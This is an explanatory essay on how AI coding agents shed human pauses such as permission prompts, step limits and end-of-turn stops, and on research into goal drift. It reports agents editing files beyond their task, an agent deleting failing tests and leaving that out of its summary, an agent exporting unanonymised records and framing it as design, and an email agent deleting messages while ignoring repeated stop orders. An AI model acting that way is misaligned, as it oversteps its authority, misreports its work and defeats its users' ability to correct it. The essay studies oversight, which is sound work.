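# The oversight lost when AI agents no longer wait for a person to say "continue"

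## What happens when a person tells an agent to continue?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. It runs commands, reads and edits files, or searches the web, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Many of the best-known agents write code, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the agents in the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code.

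Early versions of these products stopped often, either to ask before running a command or because they had reached a fixed number of steps and needed the user to type "continue". Each stop gave a person a chance to notice that the work had gone wrong. Developers have since removed most of the stops. Whether this reduced oversight depends on what the stops contributed, and understanding that requires knowing how an agent works between them.

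### The agent loop

When the user sends a message, the agent's software combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model. The model outputs either text for the user or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as list the files in a folder. If the output is a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the record of the conversation, and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that message as the point where control returns to the user.

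In a small example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. On the first pass, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. On the fourth, it reports that the bug is fixed. The user has sent one message and received one answer. Bolin notes that on larger jobs the agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers.

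A turn is the work an agent does between one human message and the next. (Anthropic's documentation uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so its `max_turns` setting limits passes rather than human messages.) A re-prompt is a human message, often just "continue", that starts the next turn of unfinished work.

When a person types "continue", the software adds the word to the record and passes the whole record to the model, including the original request, every file the agent has read, and every edit it has made. The word itself does nothing to correct earlier steps that strayed from the request, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) suggests that the agent may not correct them either. In a simulated stock-trading task, recent agents held to their goal under pressure, but when they were given a record in which a weaker agent had already strayed, they often strayed too and failed to correct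 course. Any oversight therefore has to come from the person looking at the work before typing "continue".

### Four kinds of pause

A pause is any point where an agent stops and cannot continue until a person acts. There are four kinds of pause.

A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one specific action. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and every shell command. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems they surveyed that April included user approval during a run. They write that a single request to reorganise a login module can raise dozens of prompts. Most Claude Code sessions now start in a mode where a second model reviews actions instead of the user.

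Plan approval comes before the work starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores the code and writes a proposal without editing anything, and the user accepts the proposal or sends it back. One option for accepting keeps a prompt for each edit. Another hands the edits to the second model, and the agent may then not pause for the user again until the work is done.

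The end of a turn is also a pause, although it rarely feels like one. The agent has finished or has a question, and it waits for a person to reply.

A step or spending limit stops the agent wherever it is in the task. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* for Visual Studio Code lists a default limit of 25 requests. Anthropic's developer kit has optional caps on passes and dollars. In the test-fixing case above, a cap of two passes would have stopped the run just before the edit. A run that hits such a cap returns an error label, the cost so far and a session number from which to resume, but no closing message.

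### A migration that leaves its task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace an outdated library for making web requests with its modern successor in the billing folder of a web application. The job takes 40 steps, each of which is one tool call. For the first 11 steps, the agent reads and edits billing files and runs their tests. At step 12, it edits a helper in a shared folder because the billing code relies on that helper, which still uses the old library. The login and reporting code also rely on the helper, so the agent rewrites them too. At step 40, all the tests pass.

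| Pause | When it comes | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Before step 1 | A list of billing files to change and tests to run |
| Permission prompt | At step 12, if the agent must ask before each edit | The helper's file path and a few changed lines |
| Step limit of 25 | After step 25 | A notice that the agent has reached its limit, with the work of steps 12 to 25 further up the record |
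| End of turn | After step 40 | A summary of the migration, the test result, and the full set of changes for anyone who opens it |

The invented case is plausible. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, recorded agents modifying unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. It found more generally that agents overstep while still appearing to complete their tasks.

The plan contains no warning because the agent wrote it before finding the helper. A developer who read it carefully would still have approved it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. In this case, the agent follows the plan for eleven steps.

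The permission prompt comes at exactly the right moment, but it doesn't always appear. Claude Code also has a mode that automatically accepts edits to any ordinary file inside the working directory. The helper, the login code and the reporting code are all in the same project as the billing code, so editing them in this mode would not trigger a prompt.

With the 25-step limit, the developer gets control back thirteen steps after the agent's first edit outside billing. A limit of ten would have stopped the run at step 10, before that edit, and again at step 20.

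By the end of the turn all the evidence exists, but the developer sees it through the agent's own summary. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes an illustrative session in which the user asks for a bug fix in one file and forbids changes anywhere else. The agent fixes the bug, tidies the file, alters a setting that affects the whole team, and deletes two failing tests. In its closing message, the agent mentions the tidying and the setting and reports that all tests pass, but leaves out the deletions, which are part of why they pass.

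### Drift, and what a permission does not settle

The migration is an example of drift, the gradual departure of an agent's work from what the user wanted, even if no single step looks wrong. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal that comes to dominate the overall goal through actions that may be "locally reasonable", such as when an agent runs three more searches about a film after it already has the key information. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) scores drift from 0 to 100. One model infers what the developer wanted, the code changes are translated back into a plain summary, and a model then compares the two to judge whether the agent met each intention and whether it made changes nobody requested. The migration would score well on meeting the intentions but badly on unrequested changes.

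Some evidence suggests that when an agent first exceeds its authority, the step usually looks like progress. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used three language models to judge 600 runs in which an agent had exceeded its authority. They classed 85.4% of the first violations as serving the task, with no sign of a competing error. The paper treats these machine judgements as exploratory, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the pattern is what one would expect if agents overstep because it helps them finish the job.

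Authorising an action is a separate job from noticing that an agent is heading in the wrong direction. A person can authorise an action by deciding whether the agent may do that particular thing, but noticing a wrong direction requires comparing a run of actions with a purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) calls the preservation of intent "stricter than capability authorization". An agent may have permission for everything it does and still stray from its task. Refusing an action does not ensure that the agent returns to its task either. The model receives the refusal as the result of the tool call, and by Anthropic's account the agent then typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

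In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent was allowed to contact only people who met certain conditions. Under sustained pressure, it dropped at least one of the conditions from its database queries in all 15 runs, but contacted someone outside the permitted group in only two. A person who approved each outgoing message would have seen a problem in only those two runs, but could have seen one in every run by reading the queries.

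An edit outside the task may also be necessary. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) points out that an agent may discover partway through that it has to change a file beyond its original boundary, and that strict enforcement could then prevent a correct result. The developer in the example might well have allowed the edit to the helper and refused the one to the login code. That choice depends on what the developer wants rather than on any property of the two files, and Wang and colleagues give this as the reason for keeping a person involved.

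### When a pause works as oversight

For a pause to stop a problem, four things have to happen in order, and the chance of a catch is their product:

P(catch) = P(pause comes before the harm) × P(look) × P(notice, given a look) × P(act, given notice)

Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones having gone well. Multiplying the last three gives the catch rate, which is the share of real problems present at a pause that the person notices and stops. Experimenters have begun to measure this rate in people who use agents.

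Whether a pause at the end of the turn comes early enough depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If the harm is bad code reaching customers, it does, because the developer can still throw the changes away. But if the agent deletes a live database at step 12, the pause has to come before step 12. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent acts irreversibly and then asks.

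Looking means reading the record or the changes, not just clicking through. Noticing a problem is hard. Mitchell and colleagues list what an approver needs at each decision point: expert judgement about the task, an understanding of the agent's plan and current state, a memory of its earlier actions, and some foresight about side effects. Acting requires a way to intervene and the willingness to interrupt work that seems to be going well.

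Suppose, for illustration, that the pause comes in time with probability 0.8, and that the chances of the person looking, noticing and acting are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives about a 22% chance of a catch, although no single factor is below one half. That chance would rise to 43% if the person always looked, but only to 24% if they always acted on what they noticed.

The formula is a simplification, but its parts match what researchers on oversight ask for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises an account in which an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which a tired overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Knowledge affects whether the overseer notices a problem, power affects whether they can act on it, and self-control and motivation mostly affect whether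 they look at all. The formula leaves out the harm of stopping good work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account. In the most demanding form of oversight it describes, the person intervenes when the output is wrong and leaves sound output alone.

### Six things a pause can supply

Catching an error is the most obvious use of a pause, but there are others, and the four kinds of pause supply them unequally.

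1. A check on the next action. This is what a permission prompt is for. At step 12 the developer can refuse the edit to the helper before it happens.

2. A view of the direction. At a step limit or the end of a turn, the developer can read back over the work and compare it with the purpose. A permission prompt shows too little for that.

3. A fresh statement of intent. "Continue, but leave the login code alone" is worth much more than "continue". In long runs the software replaces older parts of the record with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive this. Stated limits matter to agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which removing the explicit statement of scope from the request raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

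4. A limit on how far an error runs. This one works even when nobody is at the desk: a 25-step cap holds an agent at 25 steps until somebody comes back. It stops working once the user resumes without looking.

5. An informed supervisor. A developer who has followed the migration in pieces knows which files matter and can step in sensibly at step 30. Mitchell and colleagues tie this to situation awareness, the perception and understanding of what is going on in a system, which people lose as they shift from taking part to looking on.

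6. A record of who decided. An approval shows that a person allowed the edit. That helps when something breaks, though it can also be unfair to the person. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

### Where the pauses came from

Developers added permission prompts only partly to provide the things listed above. Anthropic described Claude Code's original defaults as "purposefully conservative", which refers to caution about damage. The step limits came about more by accident.

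*Get rid of agent limit*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, reproduces the editor's early notice. The agent stopped after ten tool calls because it was "an experimental feature", and Cursor asked users to "give the agent feedback and ask it to continue". The limit later rose to 25. In the newer notice, which a user copied into the thread *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*, Cursor no longer asked for feedback, only that users continue manually. Some users in that thread defended the limit because tool calls cost money and their results clutter the model's context. One imagined complaints from customers whose agent "charged and never stopped". Another user called the number arbitrary. Each "continue" cost as much as the original request, and people resented it. One began telling the agent never to stop at the limit, and another wondered about building a second Cursor to press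 the button.

Agents also stopped because of technical limits. Bolin writes that in an early version of Codex, users had to run a command by hand to shorten a conversation that was getting too long for the model.

Nobody in these accounts justifies a limit by how often users caught a problem when the agent paused there, and there is no sign that developers measured this when they chose the limits. The benchmark with the 17.1% figure provides some indirect evidence, since it found fewer unrequested actions in OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, than in Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. But those products differ in many ways besides their pauses, and the benchmark didn't measure what people noticed.

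Gaube and colleagues would hesitate to call such stops oversight. They define human oversight as deliberate. It "does not arise incidentally", because somebody has to assign people to it and train them. This seems right as advice to a hospital or a bank, but it is too strict as a description of what happened at a developer's desk, where a stop meant to control server costs gave the same opportunity to look as one meant for safety. Because the stop wasn't designed for oversight, though, its notice didn't help the user know what to look for.

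### The person's changing job

The user's role changes as agents stop pausing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by this role and treats it as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads, and can halt the agent but may have no direct way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is blocked, for instance by a missing password, or when a consequential action needs approval. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

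In the migration, the agent would probably ask a consultant about the helper at step 12 and explain why the question had come up. It would ask an approver to approve the edit only if somebody had marked edits to shared code as consequential. An observer would have to find the edit in the logs while the agent kept working.

The essay doesn't explain how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping". Mitchell and colleagues add the difficulty that the approver is also the user, who turned to the agent to get something done and now also has to supervise it. This applies to nearly everyone who uses a coding agent.

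## How did agent products remove the pauses?

Users were typing "continue" before agents existed. Early chat products cut off a long answer when it reached the model's output limit, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, and the user had to ask for the rest. In 2023, OpenAI added a "continue generating" button to ChatGPT so that users could click instead of typing. This pause added little oversight, because the model could only write text and the user was about to read it anyway.

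Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program, in March 2023. The user gave it a goal, and OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, such as searching the web or writing a file. Before each command, the program printed the model's reasoning and asked the user to type "y" to go ahead or "n" to quit. The user could also type "y -10" to approve the next ten commands without seeing them, or start the program in continuous mode, which never asked for approval. The documentation advised against continuous mode and warned that the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally allow.

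The step limits in Cursor and Visual Studio Code fell between these settings. The forum user had imagined a second Cursor that would press the button. In July 2025, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published a way to do much the same thing with one line of code.

### The Ralph loop

Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named the technique after the dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form, it is a script for the computer's command line:

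`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The script runs in an endless loop, each time reading a file of instructions and passing the text to the agent. When the agent finishes its turn, the program exits and the script restarts it with the same instructions. This removes the pause at the end of a turn but, at least in principle, leaves permission prompts in place. Huntley notes that the loop needs a tool with no cap on tool calls, so step limits must be removed too.

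Each pass starts with an empty conversation. The agent learns what earlier passes did from the files they left behind, including the code, the specifications and a to-do list, and picks the most important item on the list. Huntley insists on one item per pass because results get worse as the model's context fills up. In one respect, this works better than a person typing "continue", because the loop supplies the full instructions every time instead of relying on what remains of them in a long conversation. However, somebody has to edit the file to improve those instructions.

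While the loop built a new programming language called CURSED, Huntley watched the agent's output for recurring problems and constantly edited the instructions to correct them. He also threw away the to-do list several times. Even so, it took him a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword twice, for two opposing purposes, which wasted a lot of time. More pauses might not have helped, since he was already watching the output and the error was in the instructions.

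In December 2025, Anthropic released a plugin that runs a similar loop from inside Claude Code. It relies on a stop hook, a script that the agent's software runs whenever the agent is about to finish. According to the plugin's page, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the user supplies a prompt, a maximum number of iterations and a completion phrase such as "DONE". The hook stops the agent from exiting and gives it the same prompt again, with the edits from earlier passes still in place. This repeats until the agent writes the phrase, the loop reaches the maximum, or the user cancels. The page lists about 197,000 installs, but installs don't measure how many people leave the loop running unwatched.

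The iteration cap is a much looser step limit than the editors had. The library migration described earlier took 40 tool calls in a single turn. If each pass were that long, a cap of ten would allow 400 tool calls before anyone had to look. In *11 Tips For AI Coding With Ralph Wiggum*, Pocock recommends always setting a cap when nobody is watching. He typically uses five to ten passes for small jobs and 30 to 50 for larger ones. His loops usually take 30 to 45 minutes, and a small program messages him on WhatsApp when one finishes.

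The completion phrase has a different weakness, which is that the agent decides when to write it. Pocock once asked an agent to write tests for every command in one of his programs. After three passes, it reported that it had finished all the commands that users see. It had skipped a group of commands marked "internal", which Pocock himself used, and had excluded them from the coverage measurement. He now advises people to spell out which files count and what "complete" means.

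Chris Tate, a developer at the software company Vercel, relied on outside checks instead when he moved a codebase from one testing library to another. In *Unpacking the ‘unpossible’ AI coding logic of Ralph Wiggum*, Sawers (2026) writes that the job counted as complete only if the tests passed, the new library's configuration file existed, the old one was gone, and no code still imported the old library. If the run never met these conditions, limits on passes, tokens and cost would stop it. This approach suits a migration, where a script can check the result. But such checks would not have flagged the rewritten login code in the earlier example, because all the tests passed there too.

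The plugin also differs from the original by keeping the agent in one session, where the software may lose parts of the earlier work when it summarises it. This summarising is usually called compaction, and Sawers quotes Huntley as saying that "compaction is the devil". Huntley also warned against starting the loop and walking away: "You really want to babysit this thing."

Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, argues that the plugin misses the point of the technique, which was to divide work into small independent pieces rather than to run forever. The plugin also failed in cryptic ways unless Dex switched off permission prompts. A loop that restarts itself gains little if it then waits all night for someone to approve a shell command, so removing one pause gives the user a reason to remove the other. To limit the damage a bad command can do, Pocock runs unattended loops in a container,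 a closed-off environment where the agent can change the project's files but cannot reach the rest of the computer. Even then, nobody sees the command before it runs.

### Runs with nobody there

A goal command does the same job as the Ralph loop but is built into the product. The user states an outcome, and the agent keeps working towards it without waiting for further messages. Both remove the pauses at the ends of turns, so the person gives input mainly at the beginning.

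In *After 5 commits without you, your agent has left the loop*, the developer Faure describes going to bed one evening in May while an agent worked through one goal command after another on his side project. By morning it had made nine commits (saved sets of changes), and each had passed its check. He had lost no work, but there was no session log, because the agent wrote one only when he typed a command to close the session. A second routine, called "challenger", had not run either, because no bug had triggered it.

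Faure reports no problems with the code, but he lost a piece of record-keeping that he had tied to a human action without realising how much depended on that action. Developers probably have other habits tied to the same pause, such as skimming the changes before closing the laptop, and may not think to replace them when they remove it.

Faure responded with a hook that counts how many background agents and goal commands have run since he last wrote anything substantial. Once the count passes five, the hook makes the agent either test its own reasoning or close the session properly, depending on the situation. A user's message resets the count only if it is longer than twenty characters, so "OK", "yes" and "proceed" don't qualify, and neither would a bare "continue". Faure says he chose five without measuring anything, and he has so far tried the hook only on an experimental project. The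 agent carries out the check itself, so the hook does not bring a person back.

Nobody needs to be present for a scheduled run, even at the start. Dex's experience suggests keeping such runs small. A Ralph loop spent six hours bringing a messy codebase into line with a set of written standards. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other people's changes and they never merged it. Dex's team now runs this kind of loop every night and merges one small improvement in the morning.

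Larger organisations do something similar. The self-driving company Nuro has research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A pull request is a proposed set of changes that people can review before it joins the main code. The work still pauses for review at the end, but only once a day, and the review covers everything the agents did overnight.

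Always-on agents have no obvious end to their work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that even non-technical staff at Anthropic have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars, send them to-do lists and brief them on upcoming meetings. Because such an agent never finishes its task, it will stop for a person only if somebody decides which of its actions require a pause.

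Long runs were still unusual at the beginning of 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* reports, from Anthropic's data, that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed. The growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic attributes partly to its user base doubling by mid-February and partly to people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

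Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so some of the drop may have happened because they needed to intervene less.

### Users turned off the prompts first

Permission prompts remained Claude Code's default until August 2026, but by then many users no longer saw most of them. Anthropic reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-rule, which lets it run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

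An allow-rule can be narrow, such as one that covers only the command for running tests, but most of these were broader. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node. Allowing an interpreter is almost as permissive as allowing any shell command, since a short Python script can delete a folder too. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Nearly half of active users had in effect switched off prompts for shell commands if the percentages cover all active users, or about a quarter if they cover only those with rules.

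Other users started sessions in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. These made up a quarter of interactive sessions, but because that figure counts sessions rather than people, a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. Still, 62% of users had used bypass mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

These figures make it hard to treat the old default as a baseline of careful supervision. Many people who nominally worked under it had already removed the pauses, and an allow-rule written to save clicks on one project can keep suppressing prompts long after the user has forgotten it.

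### Auto mode

Anthropic stopped asking users about most actions and had a model review them instead. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Large organisations and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers had to opt in at first, but Anthropic planned to change their default too.

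In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer checks each tool call. If the reviewer allows the call, it runs immediately without prompting the user. If the reviewer blocks it, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer refused, and the user was asked what to do next. Under the old design, that question would have arrived in the same form as dozens of routine ones. At the payroll company Gusto, the reviewer has refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May.

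In a few cases, auto mode is stricter than the manual approval it replaces. For example, the reviewer never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than clicking "allow". Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, because they would let commands skip the reviewer.

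Whether auto mode reduces oversight depends on what the user did before. It replaces a person's check on each action with a model's for users who read every prompt, but adds a check for those who had allowed every Python command or worked in bypass mode. Anthropic defends the change mainly by comparing the model reviewer with typical users, who let through many more of the dangerous commands in its tests. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

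Plan approval remains available, and users seem to take it more seriously than permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. Part of this gap must arise because most individual commands are harmless, while a plan gives the user more to disagree with. Users may also reject a good plan because they want to adjust it. Still, it makes sense to keep plan approval, since users often respond with objections or changes.

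Other products also kept some of their pauses, though one of the best-known coding agents now pauses only as an exception. OpenAI's Codex has both an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, so its users face a similar choice between a reviewer and no prompts. Most of the agents in Wang and colleagues' survey still included user approval during a run, and Visual Studio Code still documents its step limit.

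### The cost of keeping an agent waiting

Developers have a commercial reason to remove pauses. At Anthropic's business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it produced about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic does not show that auto mode caused the difference, and people who were already giving agents more work may have been the first to switch it on. But there is plenty of other evidence that agents now spend a lot of time waiting for people.

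The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the study also found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* specifies that this figure applies to interactive sessions, in which the agents were waiting for instructions, confirmation or a next direction.

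The meaning of the 80% figure depends a good deal on whether it counts nights and breaks. Suppose an agent's session stays open for 24 hours and the agent works for 4.8 of them, all during its user's eight-hour workday. The agent has waited for 80% of the session, but for only 40% of the time its user was at work. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the six-to-one figure leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes and assumes that employees work 40 hours a week. If the 80% follows the same rule, it excludes nights and long lunches but includes short coffee breaks. The published coverage doesn't make clear whether it does, so the 80% is a poor guide to how long agents wait for someone who is available.

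Waiting itself also costs little, since a stopped agent is not running the model. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. Treating this time as waste is also a problem, because an agent is waiting both when its user is at lunch and when its user spends twenty minutes reading its changes. Some of the 80% is therefore oversight, and a company that tried to reduce the figure would be rewarded for cutting oversight too.

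If agents at Anthropic still spend much of their time waiting, most of the waiting is probably at the ends of turns, where someone has to read the result and decide what comes next. Ralph loops and goal commands remove that pause. Permission prompts cannot account for most of the waiting, at least in recent months, because auto mode was already the default for Anthropic staff's work in Claude Code when the company announced the change for customers in August.

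Employees often can't read the results properly. The study estimates how long they would need, at 250 words per minute, to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the figures as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Engineers therefore have to choose what to read, as a manager does with a team's emails, but the agents give them little help in choosing. One engineer compared the agents to children who demand to have a juice box opened as urgently as if they had a bleeding finger.

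Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. This "meta-work" grew from about 10% of their interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. It includes writing specifications for groups of agents, setting up dashboards and having one agent review another's output. Some of it deals with the pauses. Hochstein mentions, for example, an agent that sorts through the other agents' requests for attention.

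## How do long runs drift, and would a pause reveal it?

Removing pauses would do little harm if agents stayed on course without them. Researchers began to measure whether agents do so in 2025. Newer models do much better on the early tests, but agents that resist open pressure can still lose a user's instructions, or fill gaps in them, in ways that are hard to see in the finished work.

### Measuring goal drift

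Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund and gave each one a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one trading quarter. As the quarters passed, the agent received emails from unhappy investors and news of rivals' success. These messages all favoured the opposite goal but didn't order the agent to adopt it.

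The main drift score is the difference between two shares:

drift = (share invested in line with the goal, without pressure) − (share invested in line with the goal, under pressure)

An agent that puts 80% of its available money into suitable stocks in a calm run and 60% in a pressured one scores 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

All four models drifted when their instructions simply stated the goal. With profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that the agent should spend its whole budget on it.

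In a harder version, agents were told to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to their own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-quarter detour, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal almost perfectly after 64. Agents were generally better at buying the right stocks afterwards than at selling the wrong ones they had bought during the detour. A coding agent could similarly leave a temporary workaround in place, and a list of its actions would not show that it had skipped removing it.

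*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the pressure test in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same conditions, so the improvement came from the models, not just from clearer instructions. The detour was still harder than the pressure test. The newer models noticed when to switch back, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B then pursued the right goal poorly. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the remaining failures may be smaller today.

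These tests involved only two goals, and the right move at every step was fairly clear. In the library migration described earlier, the agent left its task because it had to judge for itself how far the task extended, not because anyone argued against the goal. The fund simulation didn't test that kind of judgment.

### Early errors become precedents

Arike and colleagues also tested why a long detour made agents drift. Distance from the original instruction did not seem to explain most of it, because most of the drift went away when they replaced the detour with a single filler message of the same length. They then kept the user's messages from the detour but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these an agent had in its record, the more it drifted, apparently because it was copying its own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this second result were not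 statistically significant, and the researchers call it suggestive.

Agents' tendency to continue a weaker agent's drift, described earlier, fits this idea, but *Inherited Goal Drift* found that it varies widely between models. After taking over from a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal. In a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency queue, most models recovered.

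*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary conversations. The researchers took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole request at once. They replaced the model's earlier replies, one at a time, with "Acknowledged" and replayed the rest of the conversation with the same user messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the final result. But most single replacements made no difference, and blanking every earlier reply across nearly 3,000 conversations raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that much of a model's history is harmless or useful.

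In the migration, the agent's first edit to the login code becomes part of the record it uses to choose its next step, so rewriting the reporting code then looks like more of the same work. By step 40, the user would see a large and consistent set of changes, and an agent summarizing them honestly would describe them all as the migration. The mistake is easiest to see when it begins, because an edit to a shared file stands out after eleven steps of billing work, and it becomes harder to see as later work depends on it.

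### Other material can outweigh an instruction

The filler test suggests that length alone does little to weaken an instruction. What the agent reads along the way seems to matter more.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row under a standing rule. In one version, the rule favoured speed by requiring the agent to rely on a stored login check instead of checking credentials again before each sensitive operation. Comments in the code argued for the extra check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs.

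GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 more readily broke rules that weakened software's security or privacy than rules that protected them, which some users would welcome. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way. It was told to anonymise all user records but also saw complaints in comments that this made predictions less accurate, and it sometimes passed the records on with people's details intact.

It also told the user that the code exported full records "without anonymization" to preserve data for machine-learning models. The message disclosed the violation but presented it as a design decision. A user would catch the violation if they remembered the rule, but they might have put it in a settings file weeks earlier and forgotten it.

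When Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of a run what goal they were following, the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal. Before typing "continue", a person can therefore easily check for drift by asking the agent to restate its goal and limits, at least if the agent has lost track of the goal and isn't hiding the drift.

### Rules that vanish in a summary

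Compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary, can drop a rule altogether. The agent then carries on without it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to tidy her email. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages without asking.

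Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Yue as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), says the agent deleted hundreds of emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards told her "You're right to be upset" and promised that it wouldn't happen again.

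Yue says that the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. That would explain why it stopped waiting for approval, but not why it ignored the orders to stop that she sent after the deletions had begun.

Yue's request for a pause existed only as a sentence in the conversation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that a boundary stated in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. A permission prompt built into the software could have appeared before the first deletion, regardless of what the summary had lost.

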